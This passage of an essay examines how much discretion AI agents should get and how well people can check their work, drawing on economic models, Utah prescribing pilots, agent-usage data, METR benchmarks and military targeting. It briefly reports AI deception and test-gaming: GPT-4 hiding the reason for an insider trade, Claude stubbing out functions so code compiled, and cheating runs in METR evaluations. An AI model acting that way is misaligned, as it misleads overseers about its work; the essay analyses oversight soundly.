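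A company could tell its AI agent to compromise, and a person might follow ruthless advice from an AI adviser. Acemoglu's case for advisers therefore depends on people remaining less likely than AI agents to take a hard line, even when the adviser keeps showing them that it works.

His later work also complicates the preference for advice by modeling how people can stop learning even if they make every final decision. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) consider a society in which people's efforts to learn add to a shared stock of general knowledge. Accurate personal recommendations give people less reason to make the effort. If effort is sensitive enough to this change and the recommendations pass a certain accuracy, the shared knowledge eventually vanishes, although everyone still gets good personal advice. Welfare is highest at an intermediate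 level of accuracy. According to the MIT Stone Center's summary of the model, the analysis implies a need for a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), four researchers from the AI company Hugging Face, oppose building agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined limits. They rank systems by how much a model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model picks between paths, decides how to use functions that developers wrote, or keeps choosing steps until it judges the job finished. Fully autonomous agents are at the top of the ranking. Developers can block a lower-level agent from contacting outsiders, but an agent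 that writes its own code might find a route they never considered.

Mitchell and colleagues gathered claims about AI agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that risks to privacy, security and safety rose with autonomy, as did some benefits, especially helpfulness and efficiency, but they found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They recommend semi-autonomous agents with reliable override systems. Their review lists what could go wrong without estimating how often it would, so it can't show that the risks outweigh the benefits in any particular use. Agents that write and run code are now in everyday use, so it matters a great deal whether the limits on them work.

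In 1980, US computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case supports human review of catastrophic and irreversible decisions, provided that people have time and a second source of information. It is much weaker evidence for reviewing the decisions of an agent that books meetings.

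### Whether deciding matters in itself

These arguments would all be much weaker if machines reliably decided better than people and never turned against them, but some people would still object. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes human autonomy as making one's own decisions and pursuing one's own ends, which includes shaping what one wants to want. A machine that chose someone's career, partner and beliefs would take away that autonomy even if every choice turned out well. The essay cites an old defense of slavery, now rejected by almost everyone, which held that food, shelter and education made up for lost freedom and that a happy slave had no need of it.

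Acemoglu makes a milder version of the claim. He writes that making decisions and thinking about how they turned out gives people a sense of purpose, and that much of life consists of discovery rather than calculation. Part of his argument is about consequences, since people who never make decisions may not learn. The rest would apply even if letting a machine decide left people no worse informed.

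The slavery comparison is strongest for arrangements that people can't leave. Unlike slaves, who didn't choose their position, a patient who asks a doctor to pick the treatment is exercising autonomy and can change her mind. The value of deciding also varies with the decision. Many people would want to choose their own spouse even if software had a better record, but few feel that way about processing invoices. In politics, one voter rarely changes a result, so the value lies mostly in the shared power to choose and remove a government. Citizens who handed that power to a wise machine would lose something even if its policies were better, though people disagree about how much better the policies would have to be to make up for the loss.

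### Competition and human failings

If agents outperform tools, as Gwern argues, a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues largely accept this. Limiting AI means giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the stronger the incentive to get around the limits. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

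Aguirre argues that nobody can win a race to build AGI if nobody can control it. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals after recognizing that neither could win a nuclear war. His argument only works on governments that agree AGI can't be controlled. A government that expects to control AGI, and fears that a rival might build it first, still has a reason to race.

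Human decision-makers also have a poor record. Davidson calls people selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and thinks that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Keeping humans in charge also doesn't settle which humans should be in charge. A dictator could replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot with obedient robots, and a person would still be in charge. Aguirre recognizes the danger of concentrated power, and proposes publicly owned AI and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

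Davidson's argument for handing over control applies only to aligned AI, and people may struggle to tell whether an AI is aligned. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher whom AI Impacts quotes, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child could interview the many applicants, set work trials and check references, but a dishonest applicant who understood the tests could pass them all.

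## The case for delegating only what can be checked

Cotra's eight-year-old could start by delegating only jobs with results that are easy to judge, such as delivering parcels, instead of handing the whole company to one applicant. The child could delegate more once trusted people had found ways to judge the rest. Under the middle position, an autonomous system's discretion should likewise grow task by task, and only as fast as people can establish that its results are what they wanted. The human time and money this takes is the verification cost.

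Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this position into an economic model. They argue that once AI can do most work cheaply, growth depends on how much of that work people can check. They think this is also why AI chat, image and coding tools caught on first, since a person can judge a reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds.

### How the two costs move apart

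The model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating it is

H / [K·(A + P)],

where H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the private data that firms hold. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of verifying the result is

w·t / S,

where w is the reviewer's pay, t is the feedback delay (how long the truth about a result takes to come out) and S is the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. If pay is $100 an hour, the delay is two hours and experience is 4, a check costs $50. With half the experience it costs $100. Computing power doesn't appear in this formula, so automation can keep getting cheaper while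 checking does not.

Hiring better experts may not help, because their pay can rise faster than their speed. If an expert with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns three times the wage, each check costs 50 percent more.

The formula multiplies pay by the delay, which counts waiting as work. Catalini and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the reviewer remains liable for as long as an error could stay hidden. But an investor who waits three years for a result does other things in the meantime, so the formula probably overstates the cost of checking slow tasks.

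A firm automates a task when a machine costs less than a worker. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than it is willing to spend. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. The last column of the table describes a hypothetical economy of 100 equally important tasks.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Matching an invoice to an order | 35 |
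| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a huge program that may hide a security flaw | 25 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe | 15 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Choosing a young scientist to fund for ten years | 25 |

Machines can do 60 of these tasks cheaply, and people can afford to check 50. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, here 10, the measurability gap. In this example the gap understates the danger, because 15 of the tasks people can check are ones that machines can't yet do. That leaves 25 tasks that machines could do unchecked, and Catalini and colleagues agree that this number is what drives the risk. If computing became cheap enough for machines to do all 100 tasks while checking stayed the same, the number of automated tasks that people could check would rise from 35 to 50, and the number they couldn't check would double from 25 to 50.

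Some unchecked work will look useful without being what anyone wanted. The model puts the amount at

X = (1 − τ)·(1 − s)·L,

where L is the amount of work that machines do, s is the share of it that people can verify, and τ is alignment, measured from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of machine work, 60 percent of it verifiable and alignment of 0.9, there are 40 units of bad output. Ten times as much machine work would produce 400 units. To keep the figure at 40, people would have to be able to verify 96 percent of the work, unless alignment also improved. Catalini and colleagues turn this into a rule for deployment: choose the most bad output that society can tolerate, and let machines do only as much work as keeps X below it.

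The model assumes that checking limits growth but doesn't show that it does. It counts human work at full value, although nobody checks most of that either, and counts unchecked machine work as worth nothing, even when it is correct. A spam filter, for example, is useful even if its owner rarely looks at what it blocked.

### Why human review may not last

Even where people can afford to review a machine's work, Catalini and colleagues expect their ability to do so to decline. People become experts partly by doing junior work. In the simplified model, experience settles at

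(practice on the job + practice in simulations) / (the rate at which experience fades).

If automation removes 60 percent of on-the-job practice and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls by 60 percent. At the same pay, each check then costs two and a half times as much. Simulated practice could replace what is lost, as flight simulators do for pilots, but someone has to pay for it, whereas junior staff used to learn while doing work their employers needed anyway.

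Experts also help to train their replacements. A lawyer who corrects a contract drafted by AI creates a record of the right answer, which the firm can use to improve the AI's next version. Lawyers might be better off if they all refused this work, but each has a reason to take the money before a competitor does. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Firms could also use these records to make checking cheaper, for instance by training software to flag the mistakes lawyers used to find. Their model leaves out this benefit because they classify any check that software can perform as execution, so the work they still call verification is expensive partly by definition.

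Firms may also choose not to check. Suppose an agent writes a safety report for $80 less than an engineer, whose reports are reliable, and a thorough check of the agent's report costs $100. One unchecked report in 100 leads to $20,000 of damage, of which the firm pays $2,000 and other people bear the rest. The firm saves $80 on each unchecked report and expects to pay $20 for damage, so it gains $60. But the total expected damage is $200 per report, so society loses $120. If the firm were liable for all the damage, it would keep the engineer. The temptation to skip checks is stronger when problems are slow to appear. For example, an investment fund run by agents can earn steady profits for years while it builds up a risk that nobody sees.

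Nobody yet knows how large these effects are. The core model doesn't estimate the two costs, the gap, the verifiable share or the rate at which expertise fades. The closest measurement that Catalini and colleagues cite is a 2025 finding by Brynjolfsson and others that employment of US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other workers. That fits the prediction about junior staff, but it measures employment, and it will take years to learn whether fewer experts result. Research on how people supervise agents, such as Anthropic's study of usage, can measure how often people step in, but not what a sound check would have cost.

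### Letting AI check AI

Catalini and colleagues warn that using one AI system to check another creates false confidence, because a checker built like the system it checks will tend to make the same mistakes. Such checks are the obvious way to save on human review, and in the model their cost falls towards zero as computing gets cheaper.

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports and 20 of them are wrong. A checker that misses one error in ten, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, would leave 2 wrong reports. A checker that believes most of the same falsehoods as the agent might leave 16, even though it also checks every report.

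There is some evidence of shared blind spots. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) cites research showing that language models, when they judge answers, are biased toward longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own. But the formal model's penalty for correlated errors is an assumption, and nobody has measured its size across real work.

A checker that leaves 16 errors is still better than no checker, which would leave 20. A poor checker does harm mainly when the firm expands because it trusts the checker. With 10,000 reports, the same checker would let 160 errors through. Some automatic checks also have little in common with the systems they test. A program that verifies each step of a mathematical proof follows fixed rules, so a persuasive but false argument doesn't affect it.

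AI can also help people check more without replacing them. Christiano's overseer, for example, uses copies of the AI as assistants. Catalini and colleagues favor tools that condense an agent's long record of actions into signals an expert can read quickly. People could also inspect a random sample of the work an AI checker approved to estimate how many errors it misses, provided they can recognize those errors.

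### Where to spend limited review

Azevedo, an independent researcher in São Paulo, starts from a fixed amount of review and asks how to use it. The paper distinguishes between a delegate's raw competence, meaning how often it is right before anyone corrects it, and the quality of what the whole system delivers afterward. If raw competence is r and a reviewer catches a share c of the errors, delivered quality is

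r + (1 − r)·c.

In Azevedo's example, r is about 0.67 and c is 0.70, so 90 percent of the final output is right. A manager who saw only that figure might decide the delegate no longer needed a reviewer, and a third of the output would then be wrong. Delivered quality can also hide a decline in raw competence. If raw competence fell from 67 percent to 50 percent, delivered quality would fall only from 90 percent to 85 percent. Azevedo calls this masking, and recommends recording both figures but using raw competence to decide how much to delegate.

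The same arithmetic shows when there is too little review to delegate at all. If a delegate is right 55 percent of the time, a reviewer catches 65 percent of errors and the target is 80 percent, the reviewer has to examine

(0.80 − 0.55) / [(1 − 0.55)·0.65],

or about 85 percent of the output. This assumes that the reviewer picks items blindly. A reviewer who could tell which items were doubtful would need to examine fewer.

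Azevedo therefore allocates supervised work according to uncertainty. The formula gives each kind of task a weight of r·√[r(1 − r)], which is highest when the delegate is right about three times in four. If the delegate nearly always succeeds, reviewers rarely find anything, and if it usually fails, most of its work needs redoing. In simulations, sending work to suitable reviewers and putting some items ahead of others raised quality from 0.545 to 0.579. (The rule for ordering the items is odd. It puts near-certain successes and failures first, although the stated aim is to check uncertain items.)

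The paper also estimates how long a system can run before someone has to step in. In a partly reconstructed software project, quality was 6.4 percentage points above the required level and falling by 1.2 points per period, so someone would have to step in after about five periods.

Azevedo acknowledges that these tests are synthetic. The simulations share the theory's assumptions, so they can confirm the mathematics but can't show that real delegates behave this way. The formulas also give every error the same weight, whereas a doctor would spend more time checking for a dangerous drug than for a useless one.

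### Utah's prescribing pilot

On October 5, 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software issues initial prescriptions for acne. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the app scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. Oversight loosens in stages, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). At first, a physician must approve each prescription before the app sends it to a pharmacy. After 100 patients, the app sends prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews each week's decisions afterward. After another 400 patients, a physician checks only a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the software moves from level 5 to level 7 while doing the same job.

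Nolla also has to meet two conditions to advance to each step, according to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95 percent of the time, and the app must not miss any "hard stop", a patient who should not get the drug. The agreement doesn't shield the company from liability.

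Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. If the true error rate were 3 percent, the chance of this would be 0.97 to the 100th power, or about 5 percent. The physicians can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at that confidence level is 3 divided by the number of error-free cases.

| Cases without an error | Error rate is probably below | Errors per 100,000 patients at that rate |
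|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These limits provide little information about rare harms. If the app seriously injured one patient in 10,000, there would be a 95 percent chance of no such injury among the first 500 patients. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 30,000 cases without such an injury.

This may be acceptable for acne creams. Nolla's chief executive points out that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which a patient can notice and usually reverse by stopping the cream. Delegating only what people can check doesn't require the same evidence for every task, but more dangerous tasks need longer trials.

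Nolla's software and the doctors will probably disagree on at least one of the first 100 cases. The software agreed with doctors in just over 96 percent of internal test cases, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. At 96 percent, the chance of 100 cases without a disagreement is less than 2 percent. The 95 percent threshold is also unreliable with so few cases. Software with a true agreement rate of 92 percent would pass about 18 percent of the time, and software with a true rate of 96 percent would fail about 21 percent of the time.

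Passing the hard-stop test may mean even less. If one patient in 200 should not get the drug, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 100 patients include no such person, and the app would then pass without being tested on a hard stop. Earlier testing can help. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, that the company had tried more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

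Disagreement with a physician isn't always an error, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Since January 2026, software from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases over the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It referred the other cases to physicians, who considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious. Because physicians reviewed every recommendation before it took effect, the figures measure the software's raw competence, which Azevedo says should determine how much to delegate.

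A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. Much of the apparent error was therefore disagreement between doctors. The sample was small and the physicians supplied the data themselves, so the results are encouraging but weak evidence of safety.

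Doctronic's pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, where a mistake can do far more harm than one involving a cream. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot's schedule is to have 250 patients reviewed in real time and 1,000 afterward. Even with no errors in all 1,250 cases, the true error rate could still be close to 0.24 percent. Requiring a doctor for every renewal also has risks. State officials told Fortune (2026) that they want to prevent lapses in medication, particularly in rural areas with too few clinicians.

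Once physicians check only a sample, they learn about problems more slowly. If Nolla's app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious mistake in each 1,000, physicians checking a random 10 percent would take about ten months on average to find the first mistake. Patients may reveal some mistakes sooner, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. Harm that develops slowly, such as bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic cream, may not appear in either the sample or the reports.

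All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the ones physicians checked, and that the software behaves the same way when nobody is checking. A narrow acne app has little opportunity to deceive its reviewers, but a general agent may have more. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader in a simulated market, made an illegal insider trade and hid the real reason from its supervisor. A reviewer who relied on GPT-4's explanation would have judged the trade sound.

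The software and its uses can also change. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns that once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny. Nolla is exploring prescribing birth control, and 500 sound decisions about acne cream would be almost no evidence that it could do that safely.

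## How much discretion a useful system needs, and how well people supervise it

The three positions disagree first about how much discretion a system needs before it is worth using. How much value is lost by keeping people in charge depends on whether they can keep the important decisions and still get most of a system's value, or whether most of that value disappears whenever the system has to wait for approval. The behavior of people who use AI agents is some evidence about which is true, because they can usually choose how often an agent has to stop and ask.

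### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes two sets of data. For Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, Anthropic could follow whole sessions. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from customers who had built their own agents on its models. Anthropic could see each of these calls only on its own, not the longer job it belonged to.

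A Claude Code turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them, and that users give more as they come to trust the product.

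Turn length is only a rough measure of discretion. A faster model finishes the same work sooner with just as much discretion, and a bigger task takes longer under the same settings. The figures on how people's habits change with experience are a more direct measure.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with fully automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

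By default, Claude Code asks for approval of each action, so new users start in the loop. Many experienced users turn approvals off and move onto the loop, where they watch and step in. Experienced users also interrupt more often, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still supervising actively, though it grants that they may be attempting harder work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user had already got enough help. Interruption rates also don't capture errors that users failed to notice.

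The agent also limits its own discretion. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. This form of oversight requires the user's attention only when the agent asks for it. But it works only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

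Among the customers' own agents, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people are less involved in the tasks where an agent makes the most choices. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8 percent, appeared irreversible.

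These numbers come from one company, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where a user can run the code to see if it works. Claude assigned the labels. When Anthropic's staff checked them by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits. People might also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Even so, the study is good evidence that programmers find discretion useful, since many chose to switch off a safeguard the product provided. Whether that was wise depends on how often the agents fail and who catches the failures.

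### How long agents can work without help

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of the work an agent can finish alone. Skilled people attempt over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. Task length is measured in human working hours, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon usually finishes a 12-hour task several times faster than a person would.

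According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of February and March 2026 at about 12 hours for 50 percent success, but only about an hour and a half for 80 percent. If a curve through those two points kept its shape, the horizon would be about 27 minutes for 90 percent success and under a minute for 99 percent. (METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks.)

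It can make sense to give the same model wide discretion in one job and almost none in another. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures are obvious and the only consequence is having to try again, but one that pays bills unattended needs a success rate closer to 99 percent.

METR's horizons are less precise than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, found that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though their doubling time barely changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon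 by ten.

METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In a November update on METR's blog, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Cheating is part of the difficulty. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

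AI companies' internal records show how agents do on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimated how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

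Using these figures, Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI reaches 80 percent success on real tasks that take people only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project. An expert who knows it might finish up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. Naam argues that this can't explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. Real tasks are also often ambiguous, and people sometimes give agents impossible tasks, which Naam tried to allow for in OpenAI's figure.

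An agent that can't finish a job alone may still do most of it. OpenAI's September report, under the same main title, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. By then, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labor, while people set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a model.

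METR's investigation of Anthropic found something similar. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed some 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Yet staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify much of this. If the estimate is about right, a company can gain a great deal from AI while people still direct the work, which weakens the claim that most of the value comes from full autonomy. The estimate doesn't show how much more the company would gain by delegating the rest of the work.

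### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the kinds of memory errors that Bun kept having. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the original had 535,496 lines, and estimates that translating it would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. It took 11 days, with Sumner supervising. He is not a neutral source, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and he now works there, but his account is unusually detailed.

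The port covered about 49,000 lines a day, and at its peak Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. To keep up, someone reading for ten hours a day would have had to read more than one line a second. Sumner could not have read every line, let alone approved it, so he checked other things.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a translation guide. Other copies of Claude then traced how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner read over the results himself and tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448.

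From then on, several copies of Claude worked on every change. One wrote the code, and two others, which saw only the change itself, were told to assume it was wrong and look for faults. Another applied the corrections. The reviewers caught some serious bugs, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But copies of one model may share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warn, so the project also needed checks that didn't depend on Claude's judgment.

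The compiler provided one such check, and at one point reported about 16,000 errors. Bun's existing tests provided another. They contain about a million assertions, each checking something the program must do. Because the tests are written in a third language, they could test the new version exactly as they had tested the old one. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only after the tests passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

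The agents made mistakes that nobody could have understood by reading a single line of code. Early on, several agents used commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that were causing trouble with empty placeholders, which compiled but didn't do what the functions were meant to do. Sumner had given up control of individual lines, but he kept overall control of the project by changing the instructions and restarting the process in both cases, instead of repairing the code by hand.

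Claude Code has run on the new version since June 17. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found traces of the new version in his own copy and quotes Sumner as saying that "barely anyone noticed". That is encouraging for a program with many users, though rare faults could take longer to appear. The case was also unusually favorable, because the old program defined what the new one should do and years of work had gone into the tests. A firm that asks agents to build a new product has no old program or existing tests to rely on, so it would have to decide what counts as correct before it could check anything.

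### How well people supervise

Few users have a million assertions to rely on, and the more agents they run, the less attention they can give each one. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10 percent were running at least 16. The report puts the agents' work at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day supervising would have about 84 minutes to check each eight hours of that work.

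People also tend to trust machines more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias. A 2024 article in The Conversation traces the idea through a 2006 review by Mary Cummings, and also cites a 1992 argument by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn that people who work with computers can come to feel less responsible for the results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

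People can satisfy a rule that requires them to watch an automated system and still fail to intervene. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 of 76 drivers crashed on the test track although they were looking at the obstacle. They had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but they expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

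The column gives other reasons for doubt. An eight-month study at a US technology company found that generative AI raised productivity but also brought fatigue and weaker decisions. In February 2026 two academics at the Wharton business school described "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's judgment as their own. Airlines have had some success against such problems by teaching pilots how automation fails and having them occasionally fly by hand. This training costs money, and a pilot supervises only one aircraft, while an office worker may soon supervise a dozen AI agents.

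Even an attentive reviewer can make results worse. Suppose an AI system decides 90 of 100 cases correctly, while a person working alone would get 80 right. The person reviews the system's decisions and corrects 5 of its 10 errors, but also overrules 8 of its correct decisions. Together they get 87 right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the system alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The teams fell furthest short when choosing between options, and did better when creating something, such as a text. Combining the two usually helped when people were better than the AI at the task, and usually hurt when the AI was better.

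Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most tested systems far weaker than today's, and on single decisions rather than long jobs. Later workplace records suggest that human help can still be useful because people can contribute something the agent lacks. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply context or a correction, and OpenAI's researchers often had to steer agents through the longer tasks.

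People also seem to have better judgment than AI, at least for now. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Review is likely to fail when the reviewer has less skill than the machine and no information of their own, and more reviewers will be in that position as AI improves.

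Governments often require human review anyway. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires at least two competent people to confirm identifications by certain biometric systems. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan's School of Information, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person at the end of the process. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

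Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it, before the public reviews the plan. This seems right, although reviewers' poor average performance doesn't mean that review is useless in every job, and someone with the authority to stop a system can matter even if they rarely catch individual errors. But an agency can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes, for instance by slipping known errors into their work. If agencies were required to do this, the public would learn more about the quality of oversight than it does from a reviewer's signature.

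Anthropic likewise argues against requiring a person to approve every action. It proposes asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer approvals. The Volvo drivers are also a problem for its proposal, because they were in a position to intervene and did not.

### When speed squeezes review

Military targeting puts more pressure on reviewers than almost any other work. The US military started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into its weapons systems, and it became a system that helps find and select targets, with a person overseeing its output. The Straits Times column says such systems can cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. A person may still make the final decision, but with little time to question what the system presents.

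In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, Maven, which Palantir now supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each target, although planners may have examined many of the targets before the war.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

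Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike.

These accounts could all be true at once. If the records wrongly listed the school as a military site, the software could have worked as designed, and an officer who saw only those records could have approved the strike in good faith. To have a real chance of catching the error, that officer would have needed a second source, such as a recent photograph, and time to look at it. The 1980 missile alarm ended safely because people had both. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't say whether the reviewers at Minab lacked a second source and the time to check it, or had both and ignored the warnings. More time would help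 in the first case but might not in the second.

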